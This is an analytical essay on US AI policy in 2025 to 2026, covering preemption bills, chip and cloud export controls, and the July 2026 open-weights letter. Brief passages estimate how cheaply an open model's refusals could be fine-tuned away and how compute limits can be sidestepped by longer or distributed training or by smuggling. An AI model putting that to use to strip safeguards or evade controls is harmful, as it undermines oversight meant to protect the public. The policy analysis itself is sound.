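Supporters of regulation did well in the midterms. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI law. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But they didn't necessarily vote for safety rules. Many were angry about data centres, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual losses of a president's party.

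Small developers hardly featured in any of this. When Leading the Future (2025) announced its first candidate advertisements, it mentioned national security, jobs, families and a consistent national framework, but not start-ups or open source. According to Gold, one of the two advertisements didn't mention AI at all.

### Overriding the states

Since 2025, the industry's main aim in Washington has been preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The table shows how the proposals have changed. It draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

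| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Preemption clause for the annual defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order against "onerous" state AI laws | In force, but can't repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models | Authors split it into several bills |
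| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which blocks new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | In a House committee |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, which would leave stricter state laws in place | Outline published, full text not yet released |

President Trump's executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. The administration also pressured individual states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. It applied only to developers that trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the White House's opposition did not spare small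 developers any regulation.

Colorado's AI Act could cover a start-up because it regulated high-risk uses. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced it in May with a weaker law based on notices, while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending. Start-ups may have benefited, but the company that sued was one of the largest AI developers.

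Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, which combines preemption with federal duties for companies that train models above 10^26 FLOP. Those companies would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and let licensed outside organisations check their work. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, says that companies which only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest requirements, while Broadband Breakfast says the bill covers only developers above the threshold. On either account, the bill would require little of small developers.

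Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his primary on 2 June, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. He and Trahan released their 269-page draft two days later, so they must have written most of it before he won. He was already one of the leading Republicans on AI, and his record may have attracted the group's support.

### What preemption would do for small developers

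Small firms have a good general case for preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. If ten states each imposed a separate requirement that cost a start-up $300,000 a year, it would pay $3 million a year, while a single federal rule might cost it $300,000. CCIA's own argument is that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. That estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI.

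The FRONTIER Act would displace few of the laws that cost small developers money. Its preemption clause covers risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, the subjects of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Preemption would free OpenAI from complying with those three states' laws, but it would not help a start-up that the laws don't cover. State rules for people who use or deploy AI would remain, so a start-up that sells recruitment software would still have to follow them.

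The June draft offered small developers more. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of the state's AI Transparency Act, the labelling law that now covers hobbyists who publish image generators. Training-data summaries and image labels seem to fall outside the three subjects in the FRONTIER Act, although the broader freeze could return in another bill.

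Small developers would have gained most from the ten-year moratorium, which covered state AI laws much more broadly than Obernolte and Trahan's bill does. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium. The narrower bill has a better chance of passing, but its remaining provisions would mainly benefit the largest laboratories. Those laboratories have less reason than a hobbyist to care about the labelling law, because they employ engineers who can add labels and lawyers who can explain the rules.

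A start-up might reasonably want preemption now if it expects to reach $500 million in revenue or fears that states will lower their thresholds. Such a start-up has more in common with an investor, who cares about what a company could become, than with a non-profit or a hobbyist.

The midterms made broad preemption less likely. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which the FRONTIER Act would become a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but not stricter ones. As of 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Unless both houses pass the current bill before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and Trahan would have to reintroduce it.

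Leading the Future may have more success using its allies to stop federal rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as its spokesman pointed out after the election, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. But the group also wants federal preemption of the state laws, which stay in force unless Congress passes a law to override them.

A stalemate in Washington leaves California's labelling law unchanged for a hobbyist who publishes image models. An exemption from that law would help her more than the FRONTIER Act would, and she would have to ask for it in Sacramento, where Linux developers got their own exemption without a super PAC.

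## Regulating chips and cloud computing instead of developers

The laws discussed so far mostly put duties on the people who make, publish or host AI software. A government can instead regulate the chips that developers use for training and the companies that sell or rent them. The American government already does this to keep advanced AI from China, and its export agency can write such rules without waiting for Congress. Few small developers sell chips or run a data centre, so most of them have no reason to oppose such rules. But these rules don't cover most of what people do with open-weight models, including some of the things that worry safety researchers.

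### Why chips are easier to control than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that four properties make compute a better target for regulation than data, algorithms or finished models. Several of these researchers worked at OpenAI, which would be subject to such controls but could also gain if the controls held back newcomers.

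Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building with its own power supply and cooling. Only about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellites can find most buildings of that size, though an operator could hide one underground. Satellite photographs also don't show which models the machines inside are running.

Compute is also excludable, which means its owner can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and while one customer is using it, nobody else can. Once other people have downloaded code or weights, the owner can no longer stop them from using their copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the American government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

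The third property is that compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is, but has no comparable way to count talent or good ideas.

The fourth is that very few companies make the chips. Some of the figures below are several years old, but they show how narrow the supply chain is.

| Step | Main supplier | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Designing graphics chips (GPUs) for data centres | Nvidia | Over 90% in the early 2020s |
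| Making advanced chips for outside customers | TSMC | 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest |
| Building the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML | 100% |
| Renting out computing of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | About 60% together in 2025 |

Nvidia's share of all AI chips is lower than its share of GPUs, because Google and Amazon design their own. Small differences in market share matter less for regulation than how many firms a regulator has to deal with and how quickly new ones can appear. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear soon.

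### Four instruments

The simplest tool is the compute threshold, which the European and American laws on frontier models already use. A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. An inspector can check that estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. A modern chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, roughly 40% of its maximum. At that speed, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take about 3,200 chips, and reaching California's 10^26 would take about 32,000. The threshold only determines which developers have duties, and doesn't restrict anyone's access to chips.

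The other three instruments put duties on whoever supplies or holds the hardware. Governments can require cloud providers to check who their customers are and who owns those customers, exporters to get a licence before shipping chips to certain countries or buyers, and a chip's maker or owner to verify where the chip is.

A server in a known place can help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply to a server in Singapore could show that a chip isn't in Beijing, but not whether it's in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. The Chip Security Act, a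 bill before Congress, has a similar aim.

| Instrument | Who carries the duty | Would a small developer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Developers above it | No, unless it leads a large developer to stop publishing weights |
| Customer checks | Cloud providers and data centres | She may have to say who owns her company |
| Export licences | Chip sellers, and sometimes data centres | Not in the United States; possibly elsewhere, through delays and shortages |
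| Location checks | Chip makers and data centres | Hardly ever, since she rents her chips or uses a home computer |

Sastry and colleagues discuss more intrusive measures, such as limiting chips' connections to other chips so that nobody could combine too many, and requiring several parties to approve a large training run before it starts. Some of their ideas are already in trials, while others still need basic research. The researchers disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

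### The AI Diffusion Rule

The American government came closest to controlling compute worldwide in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained cut off, and companies in the rest of the world faced caps on chip purchases.

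BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) gives the main limits for the middle group:

- Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.
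- Each country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, which did not include the small orders.
- Approved data-centre companies could exceed these limits if they met strict security requirements.

The exemption for small orders would have protected nearly every small developer. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it covered the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. A start-up ordering one eight-chip server would have used less than half a percent of the limit.

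The rule also created the first American export controls on model weights. Companies needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, although most transfers to allies were exempt. The controls did not apply to published weights, so an American company could have let anyone download a model without a licence, including the Chinese army, but might have needed one to send the same weights privately to a customer in India.

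Exempting open-weight models made some sense because the largest one at the time, Llama 3.1, was trained with less than half of the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. Nobody was yet publishing the kind of model the rule was meant to protect. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since rivals could already download the stronger model. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones.

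Small developers probably had little to do with the exemption for open weights. American export rules already did not restrict published information, and the Diffusion Rule used the existing definition of "published". NTIA, another Commerce agency, had also advised against restricting open weights six months earlier. Comments on the rule itself came too late to have secured the exemption, and the docket of BIS (2025) shows only 67, compared with 332 for NTIA's inquiry into open weights. The low number is unsurprising, since the rule did not restrict open weights and exempted small chip orders.

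The rule still had powerful opponents. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that the new administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and claimed that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and allied governments. A change of president alone might have ended the rule, but Gibson Dunn had expected much of it to survive because it suited the Trump administration's stated aims on export controls.

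### The rule on rented computing power

For the next eighteen months, a Chinese company could not legally buy the best American chips but could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule against these arrangements. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

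The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in, or owned from, China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even if its chips are already installed. Suppliers must ask about the centre's customers, and if it can't or won't answer, they must resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as one that picks the next video in an app.

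Twelve million TPP is the output of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as notably low, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import without a licence. It is still a lot for one hobbyist. However, WilmerHale's description suggests that the limit applies to the total used by all such customers at one data centre. If so, a hundred small Chinese firms renting eight H100s each would together exceed it, and the data centre's simplest response would be to turn some of them away.

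The rule could affect some small developers outside China too. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. Although the new rule is narrower than the Diffusion Rule in most respects, BIS abolished the earlier rule's exemption for small orders. A few other exceptions remain, but a Brazilian university that wants a single server may have to wait while its supplier applies for a licence.

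It no longer controls model weights of any kind, open or closed. But it could indirectly affect people who use open weights, because many of the models they build on come from China, including Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba and DeepSeek lose access to rented American chips, their next models may arrive later or be weaker, which would hurt a start-up in Ohio that fine-tunes Qwen. The effect depends on how much the two companies relied on foreign data centres and how well they can manage with Chinese chips.

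It is also unclear whether the rule is legal. BIS used to say that renting out computing power was a service that export controls didn't cover. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported a bill to let it control such rentals, but Congress hasn't passed it. BIS now also claims that a 2023 rule already made many of these rentals illegal. A data-centre company with Chinese customers has a strong reason to challenge both the new rule and this claim in court.

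### Fewer and stronger opponents

These rules serve national security and don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. But a government could attach safety duties to the same few suppliers, for example by requiring cloud providers to report very large training runs. It would then have far fewer parties to supervise. In the earlier example, a regulator that could make 50 inspections a year would reach 0.5% of 10,000 developers, but it could cover more than a third of the 140 largest data centres of 2023.

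A rule on large data centres also changes the politics, because those 10,000 developers have nothing at stake in it and so no reason to campaign against it. Someone could still tell them that chip controls are the first step towards registering every programmer, and some would believe it, but they would be opposing a future rule rather than one that affects them now.

The disadvantage of this approach is that the regulator faces a much stronger opponent. Olson's theory predicts that a handful of firms with billions at stake will organise easily, and the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule fits that prediction. The makers of the lead additive lost sales from every limit on refiners, but a chip maker may not mind a rule that only makes developers publish safety plans. Regulating chips directly could therefore give a safety law an opponent it would not otherwise have had.

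### Eight chips for an afternoon

Chip controls also stop working at about the point where small developers start. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, which is roughly the text of 750 books:

- Compute needed: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP.
- Compared with the EU's threshold: 10^25 is about 240,000 times as much.
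- Speed of eight modern chips: 8 × (4 × 10^14) = 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second.
- Time needed: about 13,100 seconds, or three hours and 40 minutes.

At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the job costs less than $90. The eight chips are about 1% of the limit in the November rule, and many cloud companies rent them by the hour. If a million tokens were enough to train away the model's refusals, the training would take a little over two minutes.

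As with the EU's test for modifiers, a threshold low enough to cover this job would also cover many harmless ones. Cloud providers would have to question every student and start-up that rents one server for an afternoon, and thousands of developers would then have a reason to organise against the rule. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing and accept that other rules must deal with dangerous uses that need little compute.

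### Released models, cheaper training and scattered sites

This gap exists because someone else has already done the expensive training and published the resulting model. The supply of such models is also improving. In August 2025 OpenAI, which had kept its main language models closed for years, released the weights of its gpt-oss models. After each strong release, people who want a model that capable no longer need a training run that a regulator could detect.

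Training a model to a given level of ability is taking less compute over time. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the speed used above, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, yet the larger gpt-oss model beats it on most tests of reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, used about as much compute as gpt-oss, and neither model reached the EU's threshold.

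The November rule has the same weakness. If a Chinese laboratory rented 750 H100s, just under the limit, the chips would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second and could train a model like R1 in about four months. The rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, so a customer can partly make up for the limit by training for longer. The rule works much better against the largest models, because 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would take more than ten years.

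Developers may also be able to split a training run across many sites. Normally the chips exchange results after every small step of training, so they need very fast connections and sit in the same building. Newer methods let each site work alone for a while before the sites combine their results. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents that combined their results every hundred steps. The training run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. In May 2025 the company released INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, but its training started from a model that Alibaba had already published.

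BIS evidently takes the possibility seriously. Its new limit applies to "linked" data centres as a group if they share workloads as a single system, even if they are in different places. It is less clear whether the limit applies when a customer rents 500 chips from each of four unrelated companies and connects them with its own software. Each company would be within the limit and might not know about the others.

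Smuggling is a more ordinary problem. The Associated Press article *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, had diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November. A location check might have detected chips being moved out of a data centre, but it would not have shown who was using the remaining chips.

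### What chip controls can still do

Spreading a training run over ten sites makes it harder to see from the air, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and someone still has to buy or rent them from a few suppliers. So distributed training weakens detection much more than it weakens control over sales. Experiments with distributed training have also been small so far. A run of 10^25 FLOP on borrowed machines would be more than 150 times as large as INTELLECT-1, one of these experiments.

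More efficient training also helps the companies with the most chips. When a new method halves the compute needed for some ability, a small laboratory can catch up with last year's leader, but the leader can use the method too. The largest developers will therefore usually reach a dangerous ability first. If the compute required halves every year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in a little over three years. Chip controls could give governments those years to prepare, say by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. If the first developer publishes the weights, everyone has the ability at once and governments lose that time, which is a good argument for closed models.

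For this reason, the most useful time to act on an open-weight model is before its release, when its developer has the only copy and is paying for a lot of computing. The EU's systemic-risk duties already apply at that stage, and the regulator can enforce them without finding small modifiers. But if a developer assesses a model's risks and then decides to keep the weights private, modifiers lose a model they might have built on. Opponents of SB 1047 raised this objection, and it still applies when the rule covers chips instead of developers.

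A regulator could instead try to control how people run models. An attacker who wants to run thousands of copies at once needs a lot of chips, and a cloud provider might notice. But a single copy needs so little hardware that Sastry and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find, and one copy may be enough for someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen. Narrow scientific models are even harder to regulate this way, since the most worrying of them may never need a large data centre.

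### Who controls the supply

Anyone who can cut off a developer's computing has great power over that developer, and critics worry that chip controls will concentrate this power further. Sastry and colleagues list this among the main risks of their own proposals, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. A government might refuse chips to people who criticise it, or write the rules to suit a favoured company. Cloud providers that report on their customers would learn more about what those customers are building, and three of these providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, develop AI models themselves.

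The American rules already show some of this. Under the Diffusion Rule, an approved company from the United States or a close ally could put up to 7% of its worldwide computing power in any one country in the middle group. For a company with two million advanced chips, that would be 140,000, nearly three times the normal allocation for all of Brazil. The November rule exempts American-owned recipients in Brazil from the licence requirement, although they still face the limit on renting to Chinese firms. A Brazilian cloud company that competes with Microsoft must wait for the American government's approval to import the same chips, so its customers may well move to Microsoft.

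Supporters can reply that a few firms dominated the supply of chips before any government regulated it, and that without rules these firms decide for themselves whom to serve. Government control could also widen access. Sastry and colleagues include subsidised computing for universities and small companies among the uses of compute policy, and California planned a public cluster in SB 1047. But governments can subsidise computing without requiring export licences or customer checks, so the subsidies are a weak argument for those controls.

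Sastry and colleagues suggest safeguards that would help more: limiting compute controls to risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs, reviewing the controls as technology changes, and giving people a fair procedure to challenge decisions. These safeguards would have to be in the rule from the start, because the small developers who depend on rented chips have little reason to ask for protection while the rule doesn't affect them.

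## The July 2026 open-weights letter and Nvidia's part in it

Nvidia makes most of the chips that small developers rent, and in July 2026 it publicly supported those developers. While American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia and 24 other organisations signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. More than 270 organisations had signed by early August. No general ban on Chinese models followed, but officials had never published a proposal for one, and American companies were already using so many Chinese models that a ban would have met resistance even without the letter. In November a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, damaged the company's standing in Congress.

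### From Kimi K3 to the letter

In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says its release shocked Silicon Valley. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then said the government had evidence that Moonshot had built the model by distillation, training it on the outputs of American models without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese companies that did this, according to Shepard and Eastland of Bloomberg. China denied that its developers had used distillation unfairly and threatened to retaliate.

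Some officials reportedly wanted to go further and ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Small developers had far more at stake here than in the fight over SB 1047, because an American start-up that had built its product on Alibaba's Qwen would have had to rebuild it on another model.

More than 200 start-ups, under the name Little Tech Association, were the first to object, writing to Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 22 July. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that they argued a ban would weaken American start-ups and leave the largest AI companies with a monopoly. Two days later, in his first post on X, Huang shared a second letter, which drew much more attention.

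News reports put the number of organisations that first signed the second letter at anywhere from about 20 to 77. The version released on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25. Others joined over the weekend, including OpenAI and Google, although both mostly sell closed models (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). PPC Land's figure of 77 probably includes these later signatures. The blogger Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave a total of 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put it at more than 270 the next day (EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026)), but Anthropic never signed.

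### Who signed

Few of the first 25 signatories were small developers.

| Type of organisation | Signatories on 24 July |
|---|---|
| Technology companies listed on a stock exchange (9) | Box, CrowdStrike, Dell, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir, ServiceNow |
| Start-ups that mainly train models (4) | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection |
| Other private companies (6) | Arena, Hugging Face, Mariana Minerals, Perplexity, Replit, Telnyx |
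| Investors and accelerators (3) | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Non-profits and associations (3) | American Innovators Network, The Linux Foundation, Mozilla |

The four start-ups that train models count as small developers, and Hugging Face and Mozilla arguably do too because they distribute models. "Small" is relative here, since Mistral, Reflection and Black Forest Labs had each raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

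The August list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 273 names. By a rough count, about 25 of them, or 9%, train, modify or package open-weight models without a large laboratory's budget. They include EleutherAI, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Unsloth, whose software helps people fine-tune models on cheap hardware. More than half of the 273 are probably start-ups, but most of those build products on models or sell tools for using them. All the names are organisations, so hobbyists don't appear, and none are universities. Some companies are in effect listed twice, since Microsoft owns GitHub and IBM owns Red Hat.

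At least 20 of the signatories, including Amazon, CoreWeave, Lambda and Together AI, rent out computing power or run models for customers. Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel also signed, which suggests that chip makers in general expect to gain from open models.

### The case for open weights

The letter compares open-weight models with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. It argues that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying a frontier model's price for simple jobs. It says they can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. It predicts more competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, because many organisations can adapt and sell the same model.

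On safety, the letter admits that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. It also says that closed models can leak or fail, that outsiders may not notice the problem in advance, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a "single point of failure". By contrast, it says, more people can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards.

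This argument is stronger for software than for biology, because a company that finds a flaw in its own code can often repair it within days. Whether attackers will have the technology anyway also depends partly on what developers release, because an attacker who can't train a powerful model has to get one from someone else. And a closed developer could give access only to trusted defenders, although it would then decide whom to trust.

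The letter asks the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. It opposes "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation as a normal technique and asks for targeted laws against unlawful copying from closed models.

The letter doesn't mention China or Kimi K3, although Chinese models were the ones under threat. This omission made the letter easier to sign, since a company could support American open models without defending Moonshot. Huang was more direct, saying that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models and calling many fears of hidden backdoors a misconception, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*.

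### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his answer on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He also opposed a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. He wrote that this danger doesn't depend on whether the model has open weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one China trained in secret for its army. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. He thought open-weights models could be riskier in this respect, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would only protect American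 AI companies from competition, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei instead wanted to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. He spoke well of recent industry proposals that would fully exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

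He agreed with the letter that open models increase competition for at least some uses, widen access and give customers more control. He also accepted its call for targeted laws on distillation. But he rejected its assumption that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might let someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions for each model.

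A test can measure how much a model helps attackers better than it can measure how much releasing the model would help defenders, because the benefit to defenders depends on how quickly they act. The same test could also have harsher consequences for open developers. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and monitor users, but an open developer needs a safeguard that still works after others modify the model. Amodei mentions research on training methods that might provide one. Until someone shows that these methods work, equal testing could keep the most capable open models from being published while similar closed ones go on sale. That would be justified if the open models were more dangerous, but small developers would lose models to build on even though they were exempt from the tests.

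David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, was among those who accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese rivals. The chip controls and anti-distillation measures Amodei supports would hold them back. But a ban on Chinese models would have protected Anthropic's sales more directly, and he publicly opposed one. His position is consistent with both commercial interest and concern about safety, and we can't tell from the post how much each contributed.

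The positions in the letter and the reply are closer than the dispute made them seem. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which could mean only harms that have already happened or also dangers that a test reveals. Some signatories apparently accepted the broader reading. Google signed just after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an independent body to vet advanced models.

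### What Washington did

In late July the Trump administration was preparing its own framework for reviewing the safety of advanced models. Shepard and Eastland report that Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator much like the one Hassabis proposed, and that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had called for mandatory tests. Companies disliked the improvised measures the government had used. For example, it had briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic, which responded by temporarily disabling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to stop officials from treating open models similarly.

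The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill to promote open models, was introduced in Congress on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), a Republican, says it directs the Commerce Department to support American open models by working with American companies and identifying what keeps people from adopting the models. The department would also publicise the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would help some small developers and restrict none, but it is at an early stage and will lapse in January unless both houses pass it.

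Restrictions on Chinese models began with the government's own computers. An order made public in October excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. On 20 November two House committees proposed to extend it, at the end of a seven-month investigation. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists some of their 12 recommendations:

- no Chinese models in federal systems or in work on federal contracts;
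- removal of Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- no federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them.

These bans would still let most private companies use Chinese models, but a small firm that works for the government might have to replace a model it had spent months adapting.

The committees' report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models with equipment from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone networks. Small rural phone companies kept buying Huawei equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, because it was cheap and worked. Years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese equipment. This precedent is discouraging for small developers, because the phone companies were compensated for their dependence on Huawei but couldn't keep the equipment. The committees expect models to be harder to remove,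 because anyone can download one, rename it and build it into another product.

They have some evidence of danger. In September an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A federal standards agency called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. The committees say someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This evidence weakens the argument that open models are too far behind to be dangerous. But a ban on their use by federal contractors would do little about attackers, as Amodei had said of the wider ban.

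The committees were vaguer about the danger to companies that use Chinese models. Uren (2026) complains in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that their warning about hidden security problems would apply to any AI system. The food delivery company DoorDash, which uses Chinese models and signed the letter, told the committees that it treats a model's outputs as untrusted and checks the files it downloads.

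The committees also adopted proposals close to the letter's positive requests. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes their plan for a national open-weight initiative, with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access would let American developers distill these models with permission. If Congress funded the plan, both small developers and the companies that sell the chips would benefit.

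The lobbying continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group evidently didn't think the July letter had settled the matter.

### Customers and rivalry with China

The letter may have helped prevent a general ban, but there is no draft law to compare before and after the objections, as there is in the EU and California. Officials were still discussing options in July 2026, and some of those options may never have had much support. OpenAI's signature was perhaps the most persuasive part of the letter, because a ban would have protected OpenAI from cheap competition. An account from inside the administration could show whether the letter or the signature influenced officials.

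The number of American companies already using these models explains more. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of American usage, measured by volume of text, on OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to different models. That share is a poor guide to the whole economy. OpenRouter's customers shop around for models, so they probably use cheap ones more than most people do. But, as the House committees warned, its figures also leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

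Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb also uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the coding company Cursor built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi. A ban would therefore have had opponents in many industries, much as the supplement makers had customers in every district. It would also have been hard to enforce, for the reason the committees gave about renamed copies.

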